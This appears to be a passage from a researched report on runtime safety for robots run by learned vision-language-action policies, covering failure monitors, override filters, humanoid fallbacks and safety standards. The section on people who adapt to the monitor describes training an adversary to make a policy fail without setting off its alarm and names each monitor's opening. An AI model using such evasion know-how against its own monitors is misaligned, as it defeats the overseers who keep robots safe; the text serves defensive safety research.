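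A developer can also prepare a monitor for changed conditions by training and calibrating it on deliberately altered scenes. *SAFECAST* (2026) takes this approach, and its monitor detects failures under changed conditions better than SAFE does. This should help with the changes the developer anticipates.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose the tea robot makes 1,000 handovers and fails in 1% of them. A monitor that detects 80% of failures and has a 5% false-alarm rate would detect 8 failures and miss 2. It would also raise about 50 false alarms during the 990 successful handovers. Only 8 of about 58 alarms, or 14%, would be real.

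In a home that serves twenty cups a day, the monitor would raise about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every six days, so staff would probably stop responding quickly.

This problem doesn't show up in most papers' tests because so many of the test runs fail. If half of the 1,000 runs failed, as in Bhardwaj and colleagues' comparison, the same monitor would raise 400 true alarms and 25 false ones. At a failure rate of 1%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% for half of the alarms to be real. Conformal calibration needs at least 124 successful runs for a rate that low, and the higher alarm threshold would cause the monitor to miss more failures.

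In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) show that a probe can separate failures well in hindsight without giving usable warnings. They partly blocked the robot's view, which reduced its success rate from 57% to 17%, and fitted a probe to recognise the steps leading up to a failure. When they analysed failed runs afterwards, the probe identified these steps with an AUROC of 0.97. But on runs with a clear view, it gave an average of 3.3 separate warnings per run.

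### Failing at a task and endangering a person

Most of these studies label a run by whether the robot reached its goal, so the labels, like benchmark scores, leave out harm along the way. If the robot knocks a resident's arm and then delivers the tea, the run may end up in the calibration set, where any rise in the score caused by the knock would push the threshold up. The progress probe would score the knock near zero if the task stayed on schedule.

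Detecting danger to people requires different data. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) built a set of test scenes from injury reports collected in the emergency departments of about 100 American hospitals. These reports are a good source of real hazards, but a model can recognise that hot tea is dangerous and still fail to detect that the robot's elbow is about to hit someone.

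*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark called TouchSafeBench. The researchers simulated a four-legged robot sharing furnished rooms with a person, and gave three vision-language models short clips, each with images from three moments. In one test, the models judged whether the robot was touching nothing, an object or the person. In the other, they judged whether a collision was about to happen. Each test had 450 clips, divided equally between the three answers.

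The score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. Each F1 score combines the share of the model's uses of an answer that were right with the share of cases where that answer was correct that the model found. Guessing would score about 33%. The best model scored 56% for current contact, and the best early-warning score was 51%. A human expert who saw the clips from all camera angles scored 74% and 75% on the same two tasks, so the images contain a good deal of information that the models did not use.

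With all camera angles, GPT-5.5 falsely warned of a collision in 74% of near misses, the clips in which the robot came close to the person without touching them. The human expert did so in 22%. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics, gave far fewer false alarms but was no better at telling the three cases apart. Near misses are common in a day room, so a monitor like GPT-5.5 would keep stopping the robot.

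Wang and colleagues repeated part of the test with recordings of a real robot moving among people. GPT-5.5 was asked whether the robot was within a metre of somebody and was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The camera was on a person's head rather than the robot, which may have made the task harder. Newer models may do better, but these results do not support using a general vision-language model as the only protection for people.

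A monitor can instead learn from examples of harm. Zhang and colleagues, whose RedVLA search put knives and cups in the usual path of a robot's arm, used the unsafe runs it found to train a monitor called SimpleVLA-Guard. It reads the activations of the policy π0 and halts the robot when it predicts a violation. Zhang and colleagues calibrated it for a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Tasks | Violations without guard | Violations with guard | Loss of success on normal tasks |
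|---|---|---|---|
| Included in training | 90.9% | 31.4% | 4.1 points |
| Not included | 98.3% | 46.7% | 10.0 points |

The guard reduces violations by up to 59.5 percentage points, a large improvement for a small network. The loss of 10 points on new tasks is twice the false-alarm target, as one might expect when the new runs differ from the calibration runs. The guard also missed nearly half of the violations on those tasks, even though the hazards came from the same search as its training data. None of the scenes contained a person, so we don't know whether the guard would react to a hand in the arm's path as it does to a knife.

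### Does the alarm come in time?

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how many failures each monitor had detected at different points in a run, with thresholds that allowed 5% false alarms:

| Monitor | First quarter | Halfway | Three quarters | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress probe | 0% | 19% | 54% | 64% |
| SAFE, without memory | 0% | 8% | 41% | 77% |
| SAFE, with memory | 11% | 37% | 59% | 72% |

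In a 30-second handover, all three would raise no alarm in the first 15 seconds for most failures. Some of those failures may not have begun by then, but the table doesn't show when each alarm came relative to the start of the failure.

Some studies do not require a warning to come before the failure. In the surgical study, a failure counts as detected if the score passes the threshold at or after the moment human annotators judged that things had gone wrong. Park and colleagues report alarms close to the start of the failure. An alarm at that point still saves time if the robot has dropped a candy bag, but it comes too late to prevent a spill of hot tea.

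*RESCUE* tests whether recovery is still possible when the alarm sounds. Its monitor that counts steps without progress tended to raise the alarm late by this standard, because those steps have to accumulate first.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) scores an action before the robot carries it out, to warn of failure earlier. One network recognises failure from camera images, and another predicts how the first network's internal description of the scene will change if the robot executes its planned movements. The monitor raises an alarm if either the present or the predicted scene looks like a failure. The benefit over SAFE depends on the policy. With OpenVLA, the average alarm came 33% of the way through a failed run, compared with 64% for SAFE, and balanced accuracy was 77%, compared with 69%. With π0, the alarms were slightly later than SAFE's and about as accurate.

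An early alarm is of little use if the monitor is inaccurate. STAC raised alarms for π0 earlier than ReAP did, on average 24% of the way through the run, but its balanced accuracy was 58%, not much better than guessing.

A monitor has much less time to warn of contact with a person than of a failed task. In TouchSafeBench, the clips that should trigger a warning about a person end between 0.17 and 0.67 seconds before contact. A robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 17 to 67 centimetres in that time, and it still has to brake. The vision-language monitor that Park and colleagues tested took 2.3 seconds to judge each step, so the collision would happen before it gave an answer. Their monitor that reads activations takes about a millisecond, which is fast enough, but no one has shown that monitors of this kind can predict contact with a person.

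### People who adapt to the monitor

A monitor that reads activations might have detected the adversaries in the humanoid games. But random opponents produced activations almost as unusual, so a threshold low enough to catch the adversaries would probably have flagged many harmless opponents too.

None of these monitoring studies trained an opponent to make the policy fail without setting off the alarm. The experiment would be straightforward. Once the developer has frozen the monitor, it is part of the environment just as the frozen policy is, so ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a way past both. The adversary's reward could be

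R = F − c · A,

where F is 1 if the policy fails, A is 1 if the monitor raises an alarm first, and c is a penalty. Each type of monitor leaves an obvious opening. Against STAC, the adversary needs to make the policy confidently wrong, and against the progress probe, it needs a failure that happens on schedule. The teenagers who wave trays at the tea robot could find such an opening by accident, or they could learn to set off the alarm and stop the robot whenever they liked.

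Theory offers little help here. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026), which concerns learned control of radio networks, notes that the guarantees its authors know of assume a monitor makes either no errors or random ones. The errors an adversary causes are not random, because they occur exactly when a failure is coming.

Some evidence suggests that monitoring can help even against an adversary who understands it. In *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, Singh (2026) let an adversary see a monitor's rule and current score, and the monitor still cut violations from 12 to 3.8 per 24 tasks. The monitor counts past violations and withdraws the system's permission to continue when there are too many, so the system also carried out fewer tasks. Singh did not test VLAs that control a robot directly, and a monitor that reacts only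 after several violations would be unsuitable for a care home, where each violation could scald someone.

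## What can override the policy, and what does the override guarantee?

An alarm prevents harm only if something responds to it in time. Calling a member of staff is too slow when a cup is about to tip, so the robot needs a component that can override the policy by itself. Control engineers built such components long before robots ran on learned policies, and some come with mathematical guarantees. These guarantees depend on assumptions about people, sensors and what the robot does when the policy is overridden.

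### An untrusted policy with a trusted backup

In the 1990s, control engineers introduced the Simplex architecture as a safe way to upgrade the software of a running system. It pairs a capable controller that nobody has verified with a simple one that somebody has. A check runs at every step, and a switching rule decides which controller acts:

executed action = π(o) if the check passes, otherwise the fallback's action,

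where π(o) is the policy's proposal. For the tea robot, the fallback could be a controlled stop with the cup held level, and the check could ask whether the robot would still be able to stop in time after carrying out the proposal.

This division of labour works because checking an action is often easier than choosing one. An engineer can specify how fast the arm may move near a frail person, even though nobody can specify by hand how to pass that person a cup. The fallback can also be crude, since it only has to avoid harm.

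The override has to switch to the fallback while the fallback still works. If the robot needs 15 centimetres to stop, a check that triggers 10 centimetres from a person acts too late. The rule for handing control back also matters, because a policy that regains control as soon as the danger has passed may output the same action again, making the robot lurch back and forth.

This design appeals to makers because the safety argument depends on the check and the fallback, so they can change the policy every month without a new round of safety tests. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) put a Simplex layer at the base of their proposed approach to vehicles, drones and robots that use large pretrained models. They want formal proofs to concentrate on the parts whose correctness can be specified and checked, which usually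 excludes the large model itself. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't test a working robot.

### Keeping a distance

The simplest check used with industrial robots compares the distance to the nearest person with a protective separation distance. The robot must begin to stop before anyone gets closer than

S = v_h (T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, T_s is the time it then takes to stop, and B is the distance it covers while braking. C is a margin for sensor errors and for an outstretched arm that the sensors may detect late.

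Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that moves at 1.0. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3, covering 0.15 metres as it brakes, and the margins add up to 0.3 metres. Then

S = 1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 metres.

This formula does not include the policy. Whatever the network computes, and however unusual a person's posture, the robot will have stopped by the time the person reaches it, provided that the sensors detect them, the brakes work and nobody approaches faster than 1.6 metres per second. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the robot needs to stop, so they could collide with it while it is still moving. Allowing for runners would raise the distance to 1.75 metres.

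A robot that keeps 1.19 metres away from everyone can't hand anybody a cup. For the last metre it needs a different kind of check, such as a limit on contact force. If we treat the point of contact as a spring with stiffness k, the energy of the collision, ½μv², turns into the energy of the compressed spring, F²/2k, so the peak force is

F = v √(μk),

where v is the closing speed and μ is the combined effective mass of the arm and the body part it hits. With μ at 8 kilograms and k at 25,000 newtons per metre (illustrative values), a limit of 200 newtons allows a closing speed of about 0.45 metres per second. This check also works for any policy, but it does nothing to keep the tea in the cup.

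### Barrier functions

The separation rule either lets the robot carry on or stops it. A control barrier function allows a more gradual response. The engineer chooses a function h of the situation that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger, then requires

dh/dt ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h is zero, it may not fall at all, so a robot that starts safe stays safe as long as it can always find an action that satisfies the condition. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed:

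minimise ‖u − π(o)‖² over actions u that satisfy the condition.

Suppose the robot must stay at least half a metre from a seated person, so h is the distance minus 0.5, and α is 1 per second. The robot may then approach at up to 1.5 metres per second from 2 metres away, 0.5 metres per second from 1 metre away, and 0.1 metres per second from 0.6 metres away. It slows down smoothly and never comes closer than half a metre.

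If the person in the example stands up and walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, the condition requires the robot to retreat at 1.1 metres per second when they are 1 metre apart. If the robot's top speed is 1.0 metres per second, no action satisfies the condition and the guarantee no longer holds. A better function wouldn't solve this, because anyone who walks faster than the robot can retreat can always reach it. The separation rule avoids the problem because it guarantees only that the robot will be stationary when somebody touches it.

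Finding a good h is the main difficulty. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Deception Game* that no general method exists, that engineers often have to design the function by hand for each system, and that the result can rule out many safe situations.

In *To Do or Not to Do*, Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026) build h automatically from the demonstrations used to train a robot arm. The function is positive where the camera can see the goal and the image resembles the policy's training images, and their filter steers the arm back when it strays from that region. On a real arm, this raised one policy's success rate from about 60% to about 87%. The policy tends to succeed in that region, but it could still do harm there. The method also assumes that nothing hides the goal unless it did so in the demonstrations, and a visitor's arm easily could.

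### States from which failure is still avoidable

A robot 10 centimetres from somebody's knees at 1 metre per second hasn't hit anyone yet. But if it needs 15 centimetres to stop, it will. Reachability analysis works out which states are doomed in this way. Let ℓ(s) be a safety margin that is negative when state s is itself a failure, and let f(s, a) be the state that follows when the robot takes action a. Then

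V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }.

V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from now on. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. Otherwise a safe way out exists, and the equation also gives the action that leads to it. A filter can let the policy act as long as the next state's V stays above a small threshold, and otherwise fall back on the action that leads to the highest V. If the model of the robot and its surroundings is exact, this guarantees that a robot starting where V is not negative will never fail.

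The exact calculation needs a value for every point on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, five variables give 10 billion points, and Hu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five variables. An arm with seven joints has fourteen variables for its joint angles and speeds alone. The method also needs a formula for failure. This is a distance for a collision, but for spilled tea the engineer would need equations for the liquid, the cup and the hand that takes it.

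### Filters inside a learned world model

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces the formulas with learned components to form a "latent safety filter". A world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change when the robot acts, compresses the camera images into an internal description z. A classifier learns from labelled images which descriptions show a failure. Reinforcement learning then approximates V by trying actions in the world model's predictions, without requiring real spills at this stage.

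The researchers tested the filter on a real robot arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. To train the world model, they recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 careful lifts and 150 lifts that spilled candy. They deliberately trained a bad policy on demonstrations that lifted the bag from the wrong end with the opening sealed inside. Without the filter, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With it, the policy spilled in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in one run with the filter and one run without it, so the filter did not interfere with competent behaviour.

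These are good results for a kind of failure that earlier filters could hardly represent, but they are not a guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues say their implementation lacks formal assurances, because the world model, the classifier and the approximation of V can all be wrong. Four spills in 15 would be far too many with hot tea. The filter also had to learn from actual spills. Spilled candy is harmless, but to train a filter against scalding people, a developer would need dummies or simulated residents, and the filter would be only as good as their resemblance to real residents.

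*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user add a constraint after training by giving the robot a picture of what to avoid. A care home could use this to keep the robot's arm away from a new oxygen machine. The method calibrates how similar a scene must be to the picture before it counts as a failure. The statistical guarantee covers only this similarity score, not the further errors in approximating V, which are assumed to be small.

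### False escapes in unfamiliar scenes

The filter for Skittles still worked when the bag was a different colour or a black cloth covered the table. It failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. In one case it began to intervene before the candy fell but could not prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the network recognised the new bags as similar objects but could not predict how they would move.

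A gap in the training data can make a filter too cautious. In a simulated driving task, Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model on data from a car that only went straight or turned left. The filter then treated failure as unavoidable in positions where the only escape was to the right.

Gaps in the training data can also make a filter too permissive, which is more dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example in which the data never showed a simulated car entering a forbidden zone. When the world model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, it produced images of the car suddenly in a safe place elsewhere. A filter that relies on such predictions will classify driving into the zone as safe.

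Their remedy is to treat ignorance as a kind of failure. They train several networks to predict the next internal description. The networks tend to agree where they have data and disagree where they don't, so the amount of disagreement u measures how unfamiliar a predicted movement is. The safety margin becomes

min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold they set by conformal calibration. If u exceeds ε, the margin is negative and the filter steers away. They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the results were:

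| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| The same, with uncertainty | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

Adding uncertainty to the filter prevented a third of the remaining failures, but the filter intervened much more often. On a real arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had toppled the tower, and the filter with uncertainty again prevented more collapses than the one without. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions appear while it works, but a visitor who walks into the day room could be both.

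The weakness comes partly from optimisation. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), points out that a planner that searches a model for good actions will favour those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. The survey also warns that components with shared data or internal representations can fail together. If the tea robot's policy and filter process images with the same network, an odd posture that causes an error in the policy may also cause one in the filter at the same moment. A cheap distance sensor that doesn't depend on the task may then be a more useful check than a sophisticated filter.

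### Does safety really rest on the check alone?

Many policies propose several actions and carry out the first one that passes the check. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, show how this can ruin a check that looks reliable. Suppose the check wrongly admits an unsafe action 5% of the time, and in some situation every proposal is unsafe. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of k proposals gets through is

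1 − 0.95^k,

which is 0.40 for ten tries and 0.92 for fifty. Nobody has to attack the robot for this to happen, since the policy only has to keep trying. If the errors always coincide, retrying does no extra harm. If they never coincide, the probability is 5% times the number of tries, so the twentieth try makes an unsafe action certain. A developer who knows only the 5% figure can't tell which case applies.

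The repair is to judge the whole set of permitted actions at once. The check issues this set before seeing the proposals, and the robot may carry out a proposal only if it belongs to the set. An action is viable if it keeps the robot within its safety requirement and leaves the fallback available. Wan and colleagues consider the worst possible policy, which may know the true state of the world, see the set and choose the most harmful action in it. They prove that the probability of this policy getting a non-viable action through is exactly the probability that the set contains one.

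Over a whole run, the probability of breaking the safety requirement is then at most

Γ + Σ ε_t + η.

Γ is the chance that the true state ever falls outside the robot's estimated range of possible states. ε_t is the chance that the check itself errs at step t, and η is the chance that the safety argument for the fallback is wrong. The ε_t values add up over time, so an error rate of 0.01% per step becomes 3% over the 300 steps of a handover. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic check that permits only actions viable in every state within the range, which reduces this sum to zero.

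The Simplex architecture and barrier functions are special cases of this result, in which the robot knows the state exactly. The theorem's bound stays the same if someone retrains or replaces the policy, even in the middle of a run, though a worse policy makes the fallback take over more often.

The override's guarantee holds only if the policy can't send commands to the motors without passing the check. The policy must also be unable to influence the check, for example through a shortcut that waives it when the policy reports high confidence. Finally, the check's estimate of the situation must remain valid under every policy. Conformal calibration on runs of one policy doesn't ensure this, so a developer who retrains the policy may have to recalibrate the check.

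The theorem also takes the set of viable actions as given. For the tea robot, that set depends on what the people nearby might do next. The guarantee holds for any policy, but only if those people behave in ways the designer allowed for.

### When the check can't tell safe from unsafe

Suppose the tea robot has to decide whether to let go of the cup. Letting go is safe if the resident has a firm grip but not if her fingers only rest against the cup, and the two may look almost the same to a camera.

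Let β be the probability that the check refuses to let go when it would be safe, and ᾱ the probability that it permits letting go when it would be unsafe. Let δ measure how well the robot can tell the two situations apart, as the largest possible difference between the probabilities of any one sensor result in them. The check permits letting go with probability 1 − β when the grip is firm. When it is loose, the sensor data are so similar that this probability can fall by at most δ. Therefore

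ᾱ ≥ 1 − β − δ.

If δ is 0.1 and the check wrongly refuses 5% of safe releases, it must permit at least 85% of unsafe ones. This limit applies to any algorithm using the same sensors, because the argument depends only on the information they provide. When δ is zero, a check that permits at least half of the safe releases must also permit at least half of the unsafe ones.

Such a robot can still be safe despite this result. A force sensor that detects the resident's pull might raise δ to 0.9, which would reduce the lower limit on wrong releases to 5%. The robot can also keep hold of the cup, which is safe in both situations, or go to its fallback. Or the care home can use cups with lids, so that an early release does little harm and the robot no longer needs to tell the two situations apart.

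### What may the filter assume about people?

Every filter described so far relies on an assumed limit on what people will do. Planning for the worst case is safest, but a person at arm's length can do almost anything in half a second, so a robot that allows for all of it will hardly move. The robot can work more efficiently if it plans only for the most likely behaviour, but it may not be safe when someone does something else.

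Deception Game is a compromise. It takes into account that the robot will learn more about a person as it watches them. In the main example, a car approaches somebody who is crossing the road and might be a pedestrian or the rider of a Segway, who can move up to four times as fast. The car assigns a probability to each type and updates it as the person moves. Hu and colleagues then carry out reachability analysis on the combination of physical positions and these probabilities:

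V(z) = min { g(z), max { ℓ(z), max_u min_w V(F(z, u, w)) } }.

Here z contains positions and probabilities, g is negative after a collision, and ℓ is positive once the car has reached its goal. The car's action is u, the person's action is w, and F gives the next z. The person picks the worst action for the car among those that fit a type the car currently considers at least 20% likely.

This restriction lets the car drive less cautiously. A person who wants to cause a collision at Segway speed must first avoid looking too much like a pedestrian, and the car can plan for that. In one simulation, the person hid their type by alternating between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a Segway rider. The car first turned to one side, which made the person reveal that they were a pedestrian, and then passed safely on the other side.

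In a simplified version of the problem that a computer can solve exactly, Deception Game had no failures in 1,000 trials and took 4.7 seconds on average. A worst-case planner, which guarded against both types at all times, also had no failures but took 6.3 seconds. A planner that assumed the likelier type was correct failed in 11% of trials. When people broke the assumption by taking actions to which the car assigned a probability of only 5%, Deception Game failed in 3.3% of trials and the worst-case planner had no failures.

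The full version has 18 variables, so Hu and colleagues had to approximate the solution with reinforcement learning. "Not completed" in this table includes both failures and trials that ran out of time:

| Simulated person | Likeliest type: failed | Worst case: failed | Worst case: not completed | Deception Game: failed | Deception Game: not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walks or rides to a goal | 10.3% | 5.2% | 54.5% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
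| Adversary within the assumption | 40.7% | 22.3% | 84.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| Adversary who breaks the assumption | 62.5% | 8.1% | 84.4% | 36.4% | 36.4% |

With ordinary people, Deception Game is both the safest and the most efficient of the three. But its failure rate rises more than sixfold when an adversary stops respecting the assumption, so the method's safety depends on how realistic the 20% threshold is. The worst-case planner should never fail in theory, but it does here, probably because the learned approximation is imperfect. Hu and colleagues say that they can't offer theoretical guarantees for approximate solutions. All of these people are simulated, and nobody has measured how often real visitors do something the robot had given a probability below 20%.

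### When stopping makes a robot fall

A controlled stop is usually a reasonable fallback for a wheeled robot. But a humanoid without power falls over, and Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop.

Agility's Digit 5 is almost 1.8 metres tall, so if it toppled it could hit somebody standing 1.19 metres away, the distance given by the separation rule. The robot weighs 129 kilograms, and if its centre of mass is a metre above the floor (a guess), its fall would release about 1,270 joules. A safe distance for a humanoid therefore has to include the length of its fall, unless its makers can show that it won't fall.

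One response is to keep the motors on for longer. According to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, an earlier Digit has a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered after somebody presses the emergency button until the robot has come to a stop without falling. Agility Robotics concluded that this was still not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, so it kept those robots behind barriers.

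According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Digit 5 moves aside or waits for people to pass when it detects them at a distance, and it can also fold its legs and sit when they come very close. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. This is a sensible fallback because a sitting robot has much less height to fall from, but getting down takes time. If it took 1.5 seconds and everything else stayed as in the earlier example, the separation distance would grow from 1.19 to 3.11 metres, and a person who comes round a corner is often closer than that.

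Sitting down also requires working motors, sensors and software, so it can't be the fallback for a fault in any of these. A controlled collapse requires less. Rainbow Robotics' manual *Emergency Stop and Recovery Procedures* describes what happens when somebody presses the emergency button on one of its legged robots. The joints stop responding to commands but resist movement, like a door with a hydraulic closer, and the robot may sink to the ground. *HUMANOIDsafety TECHNICAL TALK*, an advertisement from the supplier Synapticon, promotes similar damping for humanoids, along with safety zones that account for a predicted fall. Damping slows a fall, but the robot no longer controls where it lands. A well-designed humanoid would therefore probably collapse slowly only when it can't sit down.

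These fallbacks must be available at every moment, which is what viability means in Wan and colleagues' theorem. A humanoid carrying a full crate on a staircase has no good place to sit, so either the check must keep it off the stairs while people are near, or its makers need a fallback that works there.

### Stopping the robot on purpose

If a robot sits down whenever somebody comes close, anyone can make it sit by walking up to it. The teenagers who learned to make the tea robot back away with a tray would need even less skill to do this. They wouldn't have to confuse the policy, because the override would be working as designed.

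The closest thing to a measurement comes from the worst-case planner in Deception Game. Against an adversary that ignored the assumptions, 8% of its trials were failures, and another 76% ran out of time before the car reached its goal. Each trial was limited to 10 seconds, and the adversary had trained to keep the car from its goal by causing a collision or delaying it. Even with people who were just trying to get somewhere, the car didn't reach its goal in about half of all trials.

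The guarantees limit how often the robot does something unsafe, but they don't cover how often it does its job. A developer could measure how long an adversary can keep the robot in its fallback by training one whose reward is that time. A graded response like Digit 5's should help, since stepping aside takes less time than sitting down and standing up again.

If a robot that is easy to stop only delivers tea late, the delay is acceptable because it avoids scalding anyone. Being easy to stop becomes a safety problem when it matters where the robot stops. If a 129-kilogram humanoid kneels in a narrow corridor during a fire alarm because frightened people keep coming near it, it blocks their way out. A better fallback would be to move to the side of the corridor first, but that means driving a heavy machine through a crowd, and the check would have to be good enough to allow it.

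## What do standards, laws and safety cases require a maker to show?

A maker with a good override and months of test results still has to convince somebody else that the robot is safe. Factory machine makers have an established procedure for this, and most of it also works for robots with learned policies. It works least well for hazards that depend on what people do.

### From a list of hazards to a CE mark

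The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, requires the manufacturer to start with a risk assessment. The manufacturer identifies how people will use and might misuse the machine, lists the hazards, and estimates each risk from the probability and severity of an injury. The manufacturer must then remove each hazard by design if possible, add protective measures against the hazards that are left, and warn users about any remaining risk. For the tea robot, the manufacturer would first put a lid on the cup, then add a sensor that stops the arm, and then post a sign telling visitors to keep clear.

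The sensor performs a safety function, a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk. Engineers set a required reliability for each safety function. ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, defines five levels of reliability, called performance levels. Level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

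Nobody tests a robot long enough to show this directly, which would take about three million hours without a failure. Even if Agility's 65,000 logged hours included no dangerous failures, they would only support a limit of about one dangerous failure per 22,000 hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of sensors, relays and processors, and from how reliably the system detects its own faults.

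This calculation doesn't work for a neural network. The network can run exactly as designed on perfect hardware and still fail to recognise a resident under a blanket, and no table lists failure rates for unfamiliar scenes. Standards deal with mistakes in ordinary software through rules on how engineers write and check it, but these rules depend on somebody being able to read the program. A maker can therefore claim level d much more easily for a laser scanner that measures distances than for a network that recognises people.

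The last step is conformity assessment, in which the manufacturer compiles a technical file, signs a declaration that the machine meets the legal requirements, and attaches the CE mark. Manufacturers do this themselves for most machines, but some riskier categories need an independent assessor, called a notified body. The law states its requirements in general terms. *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary from the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA), explains that the technical details come mainly from European harmonised standards. These standards are voluntary, but authorities presume that a machine built to one meets the requirements it covers, so most makers have a strong reason to follow them.

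### What ISO 10218 covers and leaves open

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218. The 2025 edition of Part 1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, sorts robots into two classes for functional safety and gives a test for the maximum force that a Class I robot can exert. It also adds cybersecurity requirements and incorporates an earlier specification on robots that work alongside people. Its sections on safety functions cover speed limits, stopping times and distances, separation from people, and limits on contact force.

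A maker can apply all of these to a robot with a learned policy, but the contents list has no heading on machine learning. A maker that wanted a network to perform one of these safety functions would probably have to make its own argument that the network is reliable enough.

The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot". ISO argues that only an application can be collaborative, because the same arm may be harmless with a sponge and dangerous with a knife. This correction is useful but creates a difficulty for VLAs, because each new task is a new application, and an unforeseen instruction may start one that nobody has assessed.

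ISO 10218 doesn't apply to the tea robot. It covers workplaces that exclude the public, where everyone near the robot is a working adult, and ISO (2025) lists healthcare robots, service robots and consumer products among the exclusions. Service robots have their own standard, ISO 13482. A new edition was awaiting final approval in September 2026, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

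### Robots that fall over without power

Existing standards do not fully cover balancing robots. According to a proposal published by BSI, Britain's standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial sites.

ISO 25785-1 should fill part of this gap. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that ISO approved the project in May 2025 and aims to publish the standard around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. The standard has reached the committee-draft stage, according to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. The draft covers any industrial mobile robot that needs active control to stay upright, including four-legged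 robots and wheeled ones that balance. This scope makes sense because the hazard is the fall, whether or not the robot has a human shape.

However, the draft covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it won't help a maker who wants to put a humanoid in a care home. It will also come late for factories, since Digit 5 should go on general sale some months before the target date.

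European law already has requirements that are difficult for humanoids to meet. Under the Machinery Regulation, a machine must be stable enough not to fall during use, and its emergency stop must work "without creating additional risks". A humanoid that collapses onto a bystander when somebody presses the button would fail both requirements. The regulation doesn't require an emergency stop on machines where it would not reduce the risk, but a maker who omitted one for this reason would need another convincing way to make the robot safe.

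### China's six standards

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). Five of them set technical requirements, and the sixth specifies a simulated platform that tests every maker's robot in the same scenes under the same rules.

The newspaper illustrates the standards with a task much like the tea robot's, in which a humanoid picks up a cup of water, walks two metres and hands it to somebody in a chair. A robot must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to grasp rigid objects with one arm, and 85% for soft or fragile ones. It must also extract and combine information with at least 95% accuracy and update its estimate of its own posture 200 times a second. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion-control part, describes these figures as minimums.

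They are mostly performance requirements. A robot that just meets the grasping requirement could fail with two of a care home's twenty cups a day, and its success rate doesn't show whether those failures spilled a drink on anyone. The most direct protection for people is an advised maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near them. With the illustrative values used earlier for contact force, an arm moving at that speed would hit somebody with about 224 newtons, slightly above the 200-newton limit in that example. A walking humanoid would have more mass behind the blow. The newspaper calls the speed limit a red line for safety, but makers may be free to exceed it because it is only advised.

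### When does a machine evolve?

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. It requires a third-party assessment of safety software only if the software has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that always need this assessment, including vehicle lifts and safety components with this kind of behaviour.

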